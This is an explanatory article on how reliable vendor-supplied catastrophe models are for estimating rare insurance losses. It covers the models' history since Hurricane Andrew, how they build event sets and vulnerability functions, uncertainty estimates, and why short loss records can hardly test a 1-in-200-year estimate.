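# How reliable are vendor-supplied models of rare catastrophic risks?

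## What catastrophe models are and who relies on them

A catastrophe model is a computer simulation that estimates how often disasters such as hurricanes and earthquakes will strike and how much they will cost. Insurers are the main users, and they usually license a model from an outside vendor instead of building their own. The insurer enters what it insures and where, and the model estimates the losses. According to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Uses of Catastrophe Model Output* (2018), insurers can change some settings, but the vendor's scientists fix most of the workings and treat some of the core assumptions as proprietary.

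Someone who buys an estimate of a loss with a 0.5% chance of happening each year may well retire before seeing any direct evidence of its accuracy, whereas the buyer of a weather forecast can check it by the next evening.

### Why past claims are a poor guide

Car insurers can price next year's policies from recent claims because they see thousands of accidents a year and the totals change little. Actuaries long used the same approach for catastrophes, averaging between five and 25 years of losses. The American Academy of Actuaries gives the New Madrid seismic zone in the central United States as an example of where this method fails. The zone's last major earthquakes were in 1811 and 1812, so any recent 25-year average would put expected losses from major earthquakes there at zero. Similarly, a 150-year record for Texas contains no Category 5 hurricane, the strongest class, but that doesn't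 prove that Texas can't have one.

A longer record of losses is of limited help because the property at risk keeps changing. Clark (1986), in *A Formal Approach to Catastrophe Risk Assessment and Management*, gives the example of the 1906 San Francisco earthquake, which caused $364 million of losses, or $4.5 billion in 1985 dollars. Some estimates for the same earthquake striking in the 1980s exceeded $30 billion, almost seven times the inflation-adjusted figure. Clark attributed most of the problem with adjusting only for inflation to changes in where people lived and built.

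Karen Clark was then working for the insurer Commercial Union, which wanted to know its probable maximum loss from hurricanes. She simulated storms instead of averaging past losses. The weather record for 1900 to 1985 held 113 hurricanes that made landfall in the United States, and even those that hit empty beaches helped show where storms strike and how hard. Clark used that record to generate 2,000 years of artificial hurricanes and simulated their effect on the property that stood there in the 1980s. According to Business Insurance's *Cat models moved from sidelines to central underwriting position*, the idea dates from the 1970s, when computing cost too much for insurers to use it.

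Clark acknowledged that "there are no actual data to compare to" the long-run loss distribution her simulation produced. She argued that the assumptions could be checked one at a time and that insurers had no good alternative. The Academy made much the same case in 2018. This is a fair argument for using a model instead of a short claims history, but it does not show that the model's estimate is close to the truth.

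### Hurricane Andrew

Clark founded Applied Insurance Research, known as AIR, in 1987 and began selling such a model. AIR had about 30 clients by 1992, as she told Johnson (2017) in *Cat Models Impact After Hurricane Andrew*, and most insurers still managed their hurricane risk by how much premium they collected. They did not send data on the insured property to their reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. According to an AIR account in Insurance & Technology, people had settled on $7 billion as the most a hurricane could cost them.

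Hurricane Andrew came ashore near Homestead, Florida, about 20 miles south of downtown Miami, on 24 August 1992. Within hours, AIR estimated insured losses at $13 billion. Churney and Ma, writing for AIR, recall that the industry did not believe the estimate. The final tally was $15.5 billion. The Academy counts nine insurers that failed, while Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2026) reports official counts of at least 11 and a trade body's count of at least 16 over 1992 and 1993. Reinsurers started demanding to know how much property each insurer covered in each county, then in each ZIP code, and the models that could use such data became standard.

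AIR's estimate of the losses from Andrew persuaded the industry to adopt catastrophe models, but it showed less than the industry thought. AIR made the estimate after Andrew had landed, so it only had to work out how much damage a known storm would do to known property, and it came within about 16%. That is good evidence for the damage side of the model, but almost none about how often a storm like Andrew reaches Miami, which an insurer has to know to decide how much capital to hold. Although one storm could not settle that question, Clark (1992) argued in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* that Andrew was not a freak event, that it was about as intense as Hurricane Hugo three years earlier, and that insurers should expect multi-billion-dollar hurricane losses every few years on average.

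A comparison of Hurricanes Andrew and Katrina is popular evidence for the models' worth, but it cannot separate their effect from other factors. Milliman's *What is a catastrophe model?*, a primer from an actuarial consultancy, notes that Andrew cost $30 billion in 2020 dollars and bankrupted 11 insurers, whereas Katrina cost $87 billion in 2005 and bankrupted none. Milliman credits the models, which had led insurers to charge more and buy more reinsurance, and this is surely part of the explanation. But Florida had also set up a state reinsurance fund after Andrew, and new reinsurers had brought fresh capital to Bermuda. Katrina's losses also came largely from flooding, which standard American home insurance excludes.

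### The vendors

AIR, Risk Management Solutions (RMS) and EQECAT led the market through the 1990s and 2000s. All three now belong to larger data companies.

AIR was the first of the three firms to be sold. Insurance Services Office, which supplies data to insurers, announced the purchase in 2002 and kept Clark on as AIR's president (ISO, 2002). Its parent, Verisk, retired the AIR name twenty years later. Moody's, better known for its credit ratings, bought RMS for about $2.0 billion in 2021 (Insurance Journal, 2021). The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter and an engineering consultancy created EQECAT in 1994. The property-data company CoreLogic bought it in December 2013 (Insurance Journal, 2013) and has traded as Cotality since 2025 (Cotality, 2025).

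Clark left to co-found a competitor, Karen Clark & Company (KCC). In 2017 she told Johnson that the traditional models were "essentially black boxes". She had an interest in saying so because KCC was promoting more open models, but the Academy's remarks about proprietary assumptions are consistent with her criticism.

More suppliers now offer catastrophe models than the old three. Florida insurers may base home-insurance rates only on hurricane models that the state has accepted. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Models Currently Determined Acceptable under the 2023 Hurricane Standards* (2026) lists six suppliers: Verisk, Moody's, Cotality, KCC, Impact Forecasting and Florida International University, which runs a public model. Many small specialists model other perils and countries. Verisk (2026) offers models from more than 20 outside providers on a single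 platform, including models of cyber risk.

People who assess risk from AI now also use two kinds of outside product. AI risk models estimate the probability and size of harm from AI systems, much as catastrophe models do for storms. Outside evaluations are tests or reviews of an AI system or its developer by a third party. They measure how the system or developer performs under examination, but do not by themselves give a probability of harm.

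### What the numbers mean

The average annual loss is the expected loss per year over all the simulated events. To get it, the model multiplies each event's annual probability *p* by its loss *L* and adds up the products:

average annual loss = *p*₁*L*₁ + *p*₂*L*₂ + *p*₃*L*₃ + …

Suppose only two storms can damage a portfolio. One has a 10% chance each year of causing a $20 million loss, and the other has a 1% chance of causing a $500 million loss. The portfolio's average annual loss is $2 million plus $5 million, or $7 million, although the loss in any actual year will never be $7 million.

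Exceedance probability is the chance that a loss exceeds a stated size within a year. Clark's 1986 paper calculated exceedance probabilities for an imaginary insurer with about $7.2 billion of insured property. The insurer's average annual hurricane loss was $9 million. It had a 20% chance of losing more than $10 million in a year and a 1% chance of losing more than $118 million, and it lost nothing in many of the simulated years. Verisk's *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses Report* (2026) estimates that insured losses worldwide average $171 billion a year and that the loss with a 1% exceedance probability is $477 billion.

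A return period is the same probability turned upside down. An exceedance probability of 1% gives a return period of 100 years, and 0.5% gives 200, so the loss with a 0.5% chance of being exceeded in any one year is the 1-in-200-year loss. (The trade also calls such a figure a probable maximum loss. It is neither probable nor a maximum.)

A "1-in-200-year" loss has a 0.5% chance of being reached or exceeded in any given year, but the phrase can mislead people into thinking that such a loss happens once every 200 years. If the 0.5% is correct, stays the same, and applies to each year independently, the chance of no loss that large in 200 years is 0.995^200, or about 37%. The chance of exactly one is also about 37%, and the chance of two or more is about 26%. A loss this year doesn't change next year's chance, which is still 0.5%. Over a 30-year mortgage, the chance of at least one such loss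 is about 14%.

A return-period loss is a threshold, so losses in a year that exceeds it may be slightly higher or several times higher. Return-period losses also can't be added together the way averages can. The Academy ran a model on 100,000 imaginary Florida homes and got 100-year losses for hurricane wind, inland flood, storm surge and tornadoes that sum to $1,651 million. The 100-year loss from all four together was $1,458 million, because the four rarely cause their worst losses in the same year.

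All of these numbers describe chance as the model represents it. Epistemic uncertainty is the additional uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge. For example, Clark's 86 years of data included no hurricanes on several stretches of the American coast, which leaves epistemic uncertainty about whether the true rate there is zero or just low. Even if the true rate were known, whether a storm arrives next September would still be a matter of chance.

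Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. An insurer carries this risk if it buys reinsurance up to its modelled 1-in-200-year loss when the true 1-in-200-year loss is twice as large. It also carries this risk if its model is good but it looks only at the average loss.

### Who uses them, and for what

Insurers use the output first of all to set prices. In the Academy's worked example, the annual premium for hurricane wind on a Florida home with $207,500 of building cover is $11,788 in Monroe County, which includes the Florida Keys, and $306 in inland Orange County. The Monroe County premium consists of $13.82 per $1,000 of cover for the average annual loss, $15.34 for expenses, and $27.65 for a "risk load" that pays for the capital behind the policy. The Academy set that load equal to the standard deviation of the modelled losses, a measure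 of their spread. About half of the Monroe County premium therefore depends on the spread of the modelled losses, and about a quarter on their average.

Insurers also use the models to avoid insuring too much property in one area. A company may be able to safely insure a thousand homes spread around Florida, but the same number on the Miami coast could ruin it.

Reinsurers sell cover in layers. One might agree to pay an insurer's hurricane losses between the 100-year and 250-year levels, which for the Academy's imaginary homes are $1,315 million and $1,902 million. Price negotiations often start from the modelled average loss to the layer plus some multiple of its standard deviation, and for this layer the standard deviation is almost twelve times the average. Few reinsurers will have enough claims in such a layer to check either number.

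Rating agencies, which grade insurers on their ability to pay claims, require modelled losses from them. State regulators use modelled losses at specified return periods to calculate how much capital an insurer must hold. Buyers of catastrophe bonds lend money that they lose if a specified disaster happens, and they rely on a modelling firm to estimate the odds. AIR did more of this work than any other firm, according to Artemis' *Cat bond modeller AIR Worldwide to rebrand under parent Verisk*. Florida's hurricane fund must use every model the state has accepted when it sets its premiums, and the federal flood insurance programme has hired a private modelling firm to help with its rates.

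### Four meanings of "reliable"

Because catastrophe models have many uses, people who call one reliable can mean different things. They may mean that it accurately estimates average losses, correctly ranks places or portfolios, accurately estimates the rarest and largest losses (the tail), or is good enough for the decision at hand. A model can meet one of these standards without meeting the others.

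A model must be right on average to keep premiums in line with claims over the long run, but this is hard to check. Verisk's model puts average losses at $171 billion a year, while actual losses averaged less than $140 billion a year over both the last five and the last ten years, after adjustment for inflation and growth in property. The model might overestimate losses, but it is equally possible that the last decade lacked one of the years of enormous losses that raise a long-run average.

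A model can rank properties correctly by risk while getting the size of losses wrong. One that doubled every loss, for example, would lead insurers to overcharge everyone but would still put the houses in the right order. The opposite error, a roughly correct total with wrong estimates for individual properties, seems to be more common in practice. Milliman finds that two mature models usually give similar estimates for a whole portfolio but differ widely on individual properties.

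A model can get the average loss right and still get the rare, large losses wrong. For example, two models of the same portfolio could both give an average annual loss of $10 million, one from a 10% yearly chance of a $100 million loss and the other from a 1% chance of a $1 billion loss. An insurer with $300 million available to cover losses would survive the first loss but not the second. The Academy gives a milder example from real properties, comparing two Florida locations with modelled average losses of $98 and $92 a year. The location with the lower average has a 250-year loss that is 20% higher, so which one is riskier depends on which measure the buyer uses.

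Whether a model is good enough depends on how it will be used. Insurance Journal reports vendors' estimates of what Hurricane Andrew would cost if it took the same track today: roughly $100 billion from RMS and Verisk, and $70 billion from KCC. A Florida insurer checking whether the reinsurance it carried in 1992 would still be enough would reach the same conclusion with either figure. But the difference matters to an investor whose bond is wiped out once industry losses pass $85 billion, because only the higher figure exceeds that threshold.

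## How a vendor model produces a loss estimate for a rare event

Vendors disagree about what Hurricane Andrew would cost today, even though they know its track and strength. To estimate a 1-in-200-year loss, a vendor must also simulate thousands of hypothetical storms and estimate how often each would strike.

The model simulates events, estimates the wind or shaking at each building and the resulting damage, and then calculates the insurer's share of the loss.

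### The event set

Vendors build American hurricane event sets from HURDAT, a public database in which the US weather agency NOAA keeps Atlantic storm tracks going back to the 1850s. Heitfield (2026), in *Model Uncertainty and the Pricing of Hurricane Risk in Florida*, reports that every hurricane vendor in the state starts from it. The event set is a list of simulated storms, each with a track, a strength, a size and an annual rate, which is the average number of times a year the vendor expects it to strike.

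Nearly all of these storms are inventions. About 210 hurricanes reached the eastern United States in a century, according to Miller, in *Uncertainty in Hurricane Risk Modeling and Implications for Securitization*, a 1999 study from Guy Carpenter. By contrast, Moody's RMS's *North Atlantic Hurricane Models Version 23.0 (Build 2250)* (2023), a filing with the Florida commission that reviews hurricane models, lists 20,275 simulated storms that damage homes in Florida alone. (The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology has since accepted version 25.0, so some of the filing's figures will have changed.)

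To get from hundreds of storms to thousands, vendors fit a probability distribution to each feature of the historical storms, such as the air pressure at the centre, and draw new combinations. RMS also divides the coast into segments and compares its simulated landfall rate in each with the record for 1900 to 2020, separately for weaker and stronger hurricanes. Setting these rates takes judgment, and Miller called this part of the work an "art". If a segment has no severe landfall on record, the modeller can give it a rate close to zero or base the rate partly on neighbouring segments, and the data don't determine how much weight the neighbours should get. Some vendors also give less weight to older decades, which they consider less representative of today's climate.

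The most obvious possible error is a wrong event rate. The strongest simulated storms may also be too weak, or the event set may lack a whole kind of event. Gao (2026) adds in *From Manual Construction to AI-Driven Scenario Emergence* that vendors build a separate event set for each region and peril, so their models poorly represent years with linked disasters in several places. Gao proposes repeatedly feeding an AI weather forecaster its own output to simulate long periods of global weather. The test so far covers 50 simulated years, far too few to estimate a 1-in-200-year loss.

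### Hazard intensity

For each storm in the event set, the model calculates the peak wind at every location, because the damage to a house depends on the wind at that house. It bases the calculation on the storm's track, size and strength and on maps of the terrain. For an earthquake it calculates ground shaking, and for a flood the depth of water.

The modeller has to choose a formula for how wind speed falls with distance from the storm's eye and how much forests and suburbs slow the wind. Guin, Verisk's head of research, acknowledges in *Understanding Uncertainty* that different assumptions and data can lead to different equations.

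The RMS filing checks simulated gusts against weather station readings from several Florida hurricanes, including Michael in 2018. But most of the wind gauges around Michael's landfall and along its track failed, so the area with the strongest wind has the fewest readings. Insurers can't easily average out an error in the wind formula by insuring more houses, because the error tends to push the estimate for a whole district in the same direction.

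### The vulnerability function

A vulnerability function converts the wind speed at a building into damage as a share of the building's value. Vendors write separate functions for different types of building. According to Verisk's *Modeling Natural and Man-Made Catastrophe*, the company's engineers draw on published research, laboratory tests, surveys of damaged areas and insurers' claims. Guin acknowledges that damage data are scarce, especially for the most severe events, and that statistics alone can't fill the gap. The functions therefore depend most on engineering judgement at high wind speeds, which matter most for a rare loss.

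Similar buildings can suffer very different amounts of damage in the same event. For example, where an earthquake shakes the ground at 0.65 times the acceleration of gravity, repairs may cost anywhere from 10% to 100% of the full cost (Latchman and Simic, 2012, *Quantifying the Variability in Damage of Structures as a Result of Geohazards*). The function therefore returns a probability for each level of damage, including some chance of no damage and some chance of total loss.

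Differences of luck between houses mostly cancel out in a large portfolio, but a mistake in the damage curve does not. If the curve for wood-frame houses is 20% too low, the model will underestimate the damage to every such house in every storm, and adding another 10,000 of them to the portfolio will not reduce the percentage error.

The choices at each stage also multiply the number of possible models. Charles Watson and Mark Johnson built 972 hurricane models by combining nine published wind formulas, four treatments of surface friction, nine damage functions and three ways of generating storms. In most Florida counties, the highest and lowest loss estimates were extremely far apart. Guin objects that some of the models fit past losses poorly, which is a fair reason to discount the extremes. But each component had support in the published literature, so a careful modeller could have defended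 using any of them.

### Exposure data

The model next takes in the insurer's data on each building's location, construction material, age and rebuilding cost. It uses these details to assign each building a wind speed and a vulnerability function, and to convert percentage damage into dollars.

Insurers' records of the buildings they cover are often poor. *Catastrophe models* (Newton, 2014) mentions countries without a proper postcode system, missing insured values, and "heroic" assumptions about what kind of building a record describes. If an insurer knows only a building's postcode, the software may have to guess its location. A European flood model from RMS places such buildings at random within the postcode, so a house may end up on the riverbank or safely uphill. According to RMS (2008), Hurricane Katrina made the quality of such data a concern for company boards. RMS had a product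 to sell, but this claim is probably right.

Vendors also make assumptions about buildings, and these can mislead a buyer about how a new version will change its modelled losses. When RMS released version 23 of its hurricane model, insurers' modelled losses tended to rise by more than RMS had indicated. Guy Carpenter (2024) traced the difference to the mix of buildings RMS assumed for the whole market, which now contained more new and well-built homes. Most insurers' portfolios had not changed in the same way.

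### Policy terms and demand surge

The last stage turns damage into the insurer's loss by applying deductibles, limits and any reinsurance. This can magnify errors from earlier stages. If a storm does $15,000 of damage to a house with a $6,000 deductible, the insurer pays $9,000. If the model estimates the damage at $12,000, it gives a claim of $6,000, which underestimates the damage by one-fifth but the claim by one-third.

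The deductible is also why the model must include the full range of possible damage. Suppose one house is undamaged and an identical one suffers $30,000 of damage. The average damage is still $15,000, but the average claim is $12,000, because the insurer pays nothing on the first house and $24,000 on the second.

A model also has to allow for demand surge, the rise in repair costs when many people need the same roofers and materials after a large disaster. Some vendors handle this in the financial module, according to Heitfield, while the RMS filing describes a separate module for "post-event loss amplification". The adjustment depends on damage across the whole region, because an insurer with only a few damaged houses still pays the higher prices. Few disasters are large enough to show how steeply costs rise, and an error in the adjustment mostly affects estimates of the largest losses.

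The main calculation leaves out other costs, such as litigation and construction cost inflation, but Moody's RMS (2023) lets users of its hurricane model add their own allowances for them. Two insurers insuring the same houses and using the same software can therefore get different loss estimates if their staff choose different settings.

### From events to probabilities

Once every event has a loss, the model calculates the average annual loss using the sum in the previous section, with each event's annual rate in place of its annual probability. The two are nearly the same for rare events. For example, an event with an annual rate of 0.02 has a 1.98% chance of happening at least once in a year.

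The exceedance probability takes one more step. Let *R* be the sum of the rates of all events that cause losses above some amount *x*. If events strike independently of one another, the chance that none of them happens in a year is exp(−*R*), and so

chance that the year's largest event costs more than *x* = 1 − exp(−*R*)

The table below gives the rates and losses for a hypothetical event set with only five events. The fourth column gives the chance that at least one event in a year causes a larger loss than the one in that row. The last column gives the same chance when only the rate of the $15 billion event changes, from 0.002 to 0.005.

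| Annual rate | Loss ($ billion) | Rate × loss ($ million) | Chance of a larger loss | Chance after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 20 | 1.69% | 1.98% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 30 | 0.70% | 1.00% |
| 0.004 | 8 | 32 | 0.30% | 0.60% |
| 0.002 | 15 | 30 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 0.001 | 40 | 40 | 0% | 0% |

The average annual loss is $152 million. The 1-in-200-year loss is $8 billion, the smallest loss in the table with no more than a 0.5% chance of being exceeded in a year.

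If the modeller changes only the estimated frequency of one event, from about once in 500 years to once in 200, the average annual loss rises by about 30%, to $197 million, but the 1-in-200-year loss rises from $8 billion to $15 billion. A century of records is hardly enough to distinguish those two frequencies. An insurer that held just enough money to cover the old 1-in-200-year loss would now be $7 billion short.

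Other errors do not change the 1-in-200-year loss. If the largest event costs $80 billion instead of $40 billion, the average rises to $192 million, but the 1-in-200-year loss stays at $8 billion. If the modeller adds 20% to the two largest events for demand surge, the average rises by 9% and the 1-in-500-year loss rises from $15 billion to $18 billion, but the 1-in-200-year loss is still $8 billion.

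With thousands of events, the jumps in the curve are smaller. In the RMS filing, the largest storm of the year has a 1% chance of costing more than $54.8 billion in damage to Florida homes and a 0.4% chance of costing more than $87.1 billion. If every storm were 2.5 times as frequent as RMS assumed, the average annual loss would be 2.5 times as high, but the 1-in-100-year loss would rise by only about 59%, from $54.8 billion to $87.1 billion. An error spread evenly over all events thus changes the average loss by a larger percentage than it changes the tail losses, though an error in the rates of a few severe events can have the opposite effect.

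These figures refer to the largest single event of the year. Insurers also look at the total loss for the year, which can include several storms. RMS puts the 1-in-100-year total at $58.5 billion. This is not far above the single-storm figure because years with two very costly hurricanes are rare.

### Simulation error and model error

Losses from five events can be calculated by hand. In a real portfolio, the damage from each event is uncertain, some years have several events, and reinsurance terms depend on all the events in a year, so modelers usually simulate many possible versions of next year.

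*Notes on Using Property Catastrophe Model Results* (Homer and Li, 2017) describes how to simulate years of losses from the kind of event table that RMS supplies. For each simulated year, the computer draws the number of events at random, with an average equal to the sum of the rates in the table. It then picks that many events from the table, with each event's chance of being picked proportional to its rate. For each event picked, it draws a loss from the range around that event's average loss, up to the total amount insured. AIR instead supplied customers with a finished list of simulated years. In the five-event example, about 9,640 of every 10,000 simulated years would contain no event.

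The computer ranks the simulated years by their losses. Verisk's *Modeling Fundamentals Combining Loss Metrics* explains that in a simulation of 10,000 years, the 40th largest loss is the 1-in-250-year loss. Only about 40 years have losses that large, and that count varies by chance, with a standard error of about 6, or 16%. A second run with new random numbers could easily give 34 or 46 years above the same loss.

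Simulating more years reduces this simulation error. In a run of 40,000 years, about 160 would have losses beyond the 1-in-250-year loss, and the standard error of that count would be 8%. With 100,000 years, it would be 5%. The error in the dollar loss is often smaller than the error in the count. Kaczmarska, Jewson and Bellone (2017), in *Quantifying the sources of simulation uncertainty in natural catastrophe models*, measured the error in losses from RMS's European flood model with 50,000 simulated years. For property across a whole country, the standard error was 1–3% for the average annual loss and 3–5% for the 1-in-500-year loss.

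The simulation error was larger in some smaller areas. Around Bath in England, the model assumed that flood defences would hold up to about the 1-in-150-year flood. Losses jump once water flows over the defences, and the error near that point reached about 9%.

Simulation error is the easiest kind of error to measure and the least worrying. If the true rate of the fourth event in the table is 0.005 and the modeller has entered 0.002, a million simulated years will give a very precise estimate of $8 billion when the right answer is $15 billion. Kaczmarska and colleagues, all from RMS, wrote of their own model that adding simulated years to improve the average for a large portfolio would arguably be "spurious accuracy", given the other sources of uncertainty.

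The error from a limited hurricane record can be much larger than simulation error. In the 1990s, the insurer USAA used a catastrophe bond to cover most of its losses between $1 billion and $1.5 billion from a hurricane. AIR's model put investors' expected loss at 0.72% a year, and the rating agency's report gave a 99% upper bound of 0.90%. Miller noted that this bound covered only simulation error. For three other insurance portfolios, he calculated how much the limited hurricane record could change the expected loss on a similar bond. His 99% upper bounds were around three times the central estimate, compared with 1.25 times for the rating agency's bound.

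### How wide the uncertainty is

Miller estimated how a commercial model's losses might have differed if the past century had brought a different set of storms. He fitted a curve to the model's losses for a single hurricane. He then drew 210 losses from it at random, one for each hurricane on record, fitted a new curve to them, and repeated both steps 500 times. For losses with return periods of 80 to 1,000 years, 90% of the results fell between about 0.5 and 2.5 times the model's estimate.

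Almost all of the spread came from uncertainty about how costly a hurricane is. The number of landfalls was much better known, at 2.07 a year with a standard error of 0.16.

Miller regarded his interval as a lower bound on the uncertainty, since it left out errors such as mistakes in the vulnerability functions. The interval may overstate the effect of the short record, because modellers also learn from physics and from storms that stayed at sea, which a sample of 210 losses doesn't include. But the omitted errors seem likely to matter more.

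*Uncertainty in Catastrophe Models* (1999), a white paper by John Major published by Guy Carpenter, then tried to account for other sources of error besides a short record. Modellers may have chosen the wrong formulas or overlooked something relevant, such as looting or a court ruling on what insurers must pay, and approximations in the computing may have distorted the result. Guy Carpenter's *Managing Catastrophe Model Uncertainty* (2011) summarises the finding that, for an insurer with property across the United States, there was a 68% chance that the true loss at a typical return period lay between 50% and 230% of the model's estimate. If a model puts the 1-in-100-year loss at $1 billion, that range is $500 million to $2.3 billion, and there is almost a one-in-three chance that the true loss is outside it.

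The ends of this interval are close to Miller's, but Miller gave his range a 90% chance of containing the true value. Major's figure is also less certain than it looks, because Major calculated the error from the short record but relied on assumptions about the models of the 1990s to allow for other kinds of error.

Guy Carpenter accepted in 2011 that models had improved and that some of those allowances should perhaps be smaller. The historical record has improved much less. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so the 27 years of data added since 1999 have reduced it by only about a tenth.

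The interval should be wider for a smaller area, because fewer hurricanes have hit it. Florida has had about 30% of the major hurricanes on the American record and Texas about 16%. Guy Carpenter calculated that the uncertainty from the short record should be 1.8 times as wide for an insurer with property only in Florida as for a national one, and 2.5 times as wide for one with property only in Texas. For a single county, it should be roughly double the figure for its state. These calculations are rough, but the national interval is too narrow for the many insurers that operate in only one state.

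No public estimate as broad as Major's seems to have replaced it. At a 1997 conference in Bermuda, nobody from the modelling firms was willing or able to give a range for a 1-in-100-year loss. Slides from the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (2015) still cited Miller's study and called the subject "often much overlooked".

Vendors give ranges to the Florida commission, but Guy Carpenter judged in 2011 that the ranges from all three main vendors were too narrow, one of them by a huge margin. The 2023 RMS filing shows how a range can end up too narrow. RMS estimated the 1-in-100-year loss at $54.8 billion, with a range from $36.0 billion (66% of the estimate) to $75.6 billion (138%) and a 10% chance of a loss beyond either end.

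To get these figures, RMS took the one simulated storm whose average loss was closest to $54.8 billion and reported the range of damage that storm might do. The range therefore doesn't reflect any error in RMS's estimate of how often such storms occur. Its width also depends on which storm happens to be closest. The range around the 1-in-50-year loss runs from 81% to 120% of the estimate, while the range around the 1-in-20-year loss is wider, at 52% to 155%. An insurer that took $75.6 billion as a cautious figure for its 1-in-100-year loss would be allowing for worse-than-average damage from a storm of that size, but not for the possibility that such storms are twice as common as RMS believes.

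## What loss records can show about a rare-event estimate

A back-test compares a model's past estimates with what then happened. Counting severe storms, for example, is one way to check whether they are twice as common as a vendor estimates. But for a 1-in-200-year loss, even a century of records fits a wrong estimate almost as well as a right one.

### A century without a loss

Suppose a vendor estimates a 0.5% chance each year of a loss above $8 billion. If the estimate is right, the chance that a century passes without such a loss is 0.995^100, or 61%. If the true annual chance is 1%, the chance of a century without one is 0.99^100, or 37%. A century without such a loss therefore favours the lower rate by only 1.65 to 1. An insurer that had thought the two rates equally likely would now be 62% confident in the lower one.

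| Years in a century with a loss above the threshold | Chance if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 37% |
| 1 | 30% | 37% |
| 2 | 8% | 18% |
| 3 or more | 1% | 8% |

One such loss is also weak evidence, since it favours the higher rate by only about 1.2 to 1. Three or more would be fairly good evidence that the vendor's estimate is too low, but even if the true rate is double the estimate, the chance of seeing that many is only 8%.

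Real back-tests are much shorter than a century. The oldest commercial estimates date from about 1987, and 39 years without the event would favour an annual probability of 0.5% over 1% by only 1.2 to 1. Vendors also keep replacing their models, so no single version has a record nearly that long.

Estimates of more common losses are much easier to test. Suppose a vendor puts the chance of a smaller loss at 10% a year, and losses that large occur in exactly ten years out of 100. That record is about 39 times as likely if the true chance is 10% as it is if the true chance is 20%. Buyers can also check a five-year forecast of hurricane landfalls far sooner than a tail estimate. A model that fails these tests deserves little trust on rarer losses. Passing them is weaker evidence that the model is right about those losses, because the 1-in-200-year loss can depend on the rates of a few severe events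 that have no effect on an ordinary bad year.

### The 3/n rule

A loss record with no events can still set an upper limit on the event's rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gave surgeons a simple rule for estimating this limit. If a complication has not happened in *n* operations, and *n* is above 30, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about 3/*n*.

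To see why, let *p* be the chance of the event in each trial. The chance of no events in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, since any higher rate would make a clean record even less likely:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 300 operations without a death, or 300 tests of an AI system without a failure, the true rate could be as high as 1%. After 100 years without a loss, the true rate could be as high as 3% a year, which is six times the 0.5% rate of a 1-in-200-year loss.

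Showing with 95% confidence that an event's annual rate is below 0.5% takes about 598 years without the event. Even a good model would usually fail that test. The chance of 598 such years is 5% if the true rate is exactly 0.5%, and only 22% if it is half that.

Tampa, Florida, comes close to a real example. *Normalized Hurricane Damage in the United States* (Muller, Mooney and colleagues, 2025) notes that no hurricane has made a direct landfall there since 1921. A gap of 103 years, to the end of 2024, limits the annual chance to about 2.9%. This limit overstates the evidence, because Tampa attracts attention for its long gap. If ten coastal cities each had a 2% annual chance of a direct hit, we would expect about one of them to have a gap that long by luck.

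The rule assumes that trials are independent and that the rate stays constant. Hurricane years probably don't meet either assumption exactly. If dangerous years cluster, a century of records provides less evidence than 100 independent trials. In the extreme case where all ten years of each decade had the same outcome, a century would count as ten trials, and the upper limit would rise from 3% to 26%.

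If the annual chance of a severe loss changes over time, a record with no severe losses limits only the average chance over the period. Suppose the chance rose steadily from 0.5% to 1.5% over a century. The average would be 1%, and the century would still have a 37% chance of passing without a severe loss, but an insurer buying reinsurance at the end would face a 1.5% annual chance.

The rule also uses only the count. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for combining a clean record with other knowledge, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". Catastrophe models do this when they draw on physics and on storms that hit neighbouring coasts. This is a good reason to use them, but the resulting estimate depends mostly on the model's assumptions and very little on the clean record.

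Adding up cautious limits can also mislead. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism compounds. If ten regions each go a century without a loss, the upper limit on each region's annual chance of a loss is 3%, and adding these limits suggests up to a 30% annual chance of a loss somewhere. But a century without a loss in any of the ten limits their combined annual chance to about 3%.

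### What vendors can test

Vendors can test parts of a model even when they can't test its tail estimates. RMS's *Principles of Model Validation* (2012) describes six tests for its American hurricane model. Some compare components with measurements, such as how fast storms weaken over land. Another compares the model's losses for past hurricanes with individual insurers' claims. This tests the damage estimates well, because one hurricane produces claims at many companies.

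RMS also compares modelled losses with industry-wide losses, but only for storms in the previous 20 to 25 years, because older figures are too uncertain. It needs a longer record to check its average annual loss and exceedance probabilities, so it runs its model on about 110 years of historical storms and compares the results with those from its simulated storms.

That comparison is weaker than it sounds because both sides use the same vulnerability functions, so a mistake in them largely cancels out. RMS had also already used the same storm record to calibrate its event rates. The comparison can reveal a faulty event set, but it can't show that the losses are right. RMS acknowledged that industry losses are not comprehensive enough to conclusively validate the whole model.

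Vendors can disagree even about a model component with a relatively long record. In southeast Florida, Category 4 hurricanes have made landfall more often than Category 2 or Category 3 hurricanes, although stronger storms are usually rarer. RMS decided that water depth and nearby islands could explain the pattern and built the pattern into its model. According to RMS, AIR's model did not follow it. Both vendors had the same landfall record, and neither could determine from it whether the pattern was real or due to chance.

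Landfall probability, the component that is hardest to test, can also cause the largest errors. In another team's experience with one model, cited in *A Macro Validation Dataset for U.S. Hurricane Models* (Collins and Lowe, 2001), a wrong damage function might put a property's expected loss off by 20%, while a wrong landfall probability might put it off by 200%.

Pooling records from different places increases the number of trials. Thirty years of data on 20 unrelated regions and perils give 600 trials, in which a correct set of 1-in-200-year estimates should produce about three exceedances. If the true rates were twice as high, there would be about six, and a test would have a reasonable chance of detecting the difference. But pooling tests the vendor's estimates as a group, so an overestimate for Japanese earthquakes could offset an underestimate for Florida hurricanes. Pooling many insurers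 in the same region doesn't have the same benefit. A hundred insurers hit by Hurricane Andrew provide a hundred checks on the damage estimates, but only one hurricane to count when checking the frequency estimate.

### Adjusting old losses for growth

Adjusting older losses for the additional property that now stands in a storm's path could allow models to be tested over a longer period. *Evaluation of Catastrophe Models Using a Normalized Historical Record* (Pielke, Landsea and colleagues, 1999) proposed using such adjusted losses as a baseline that models should have to outperform.

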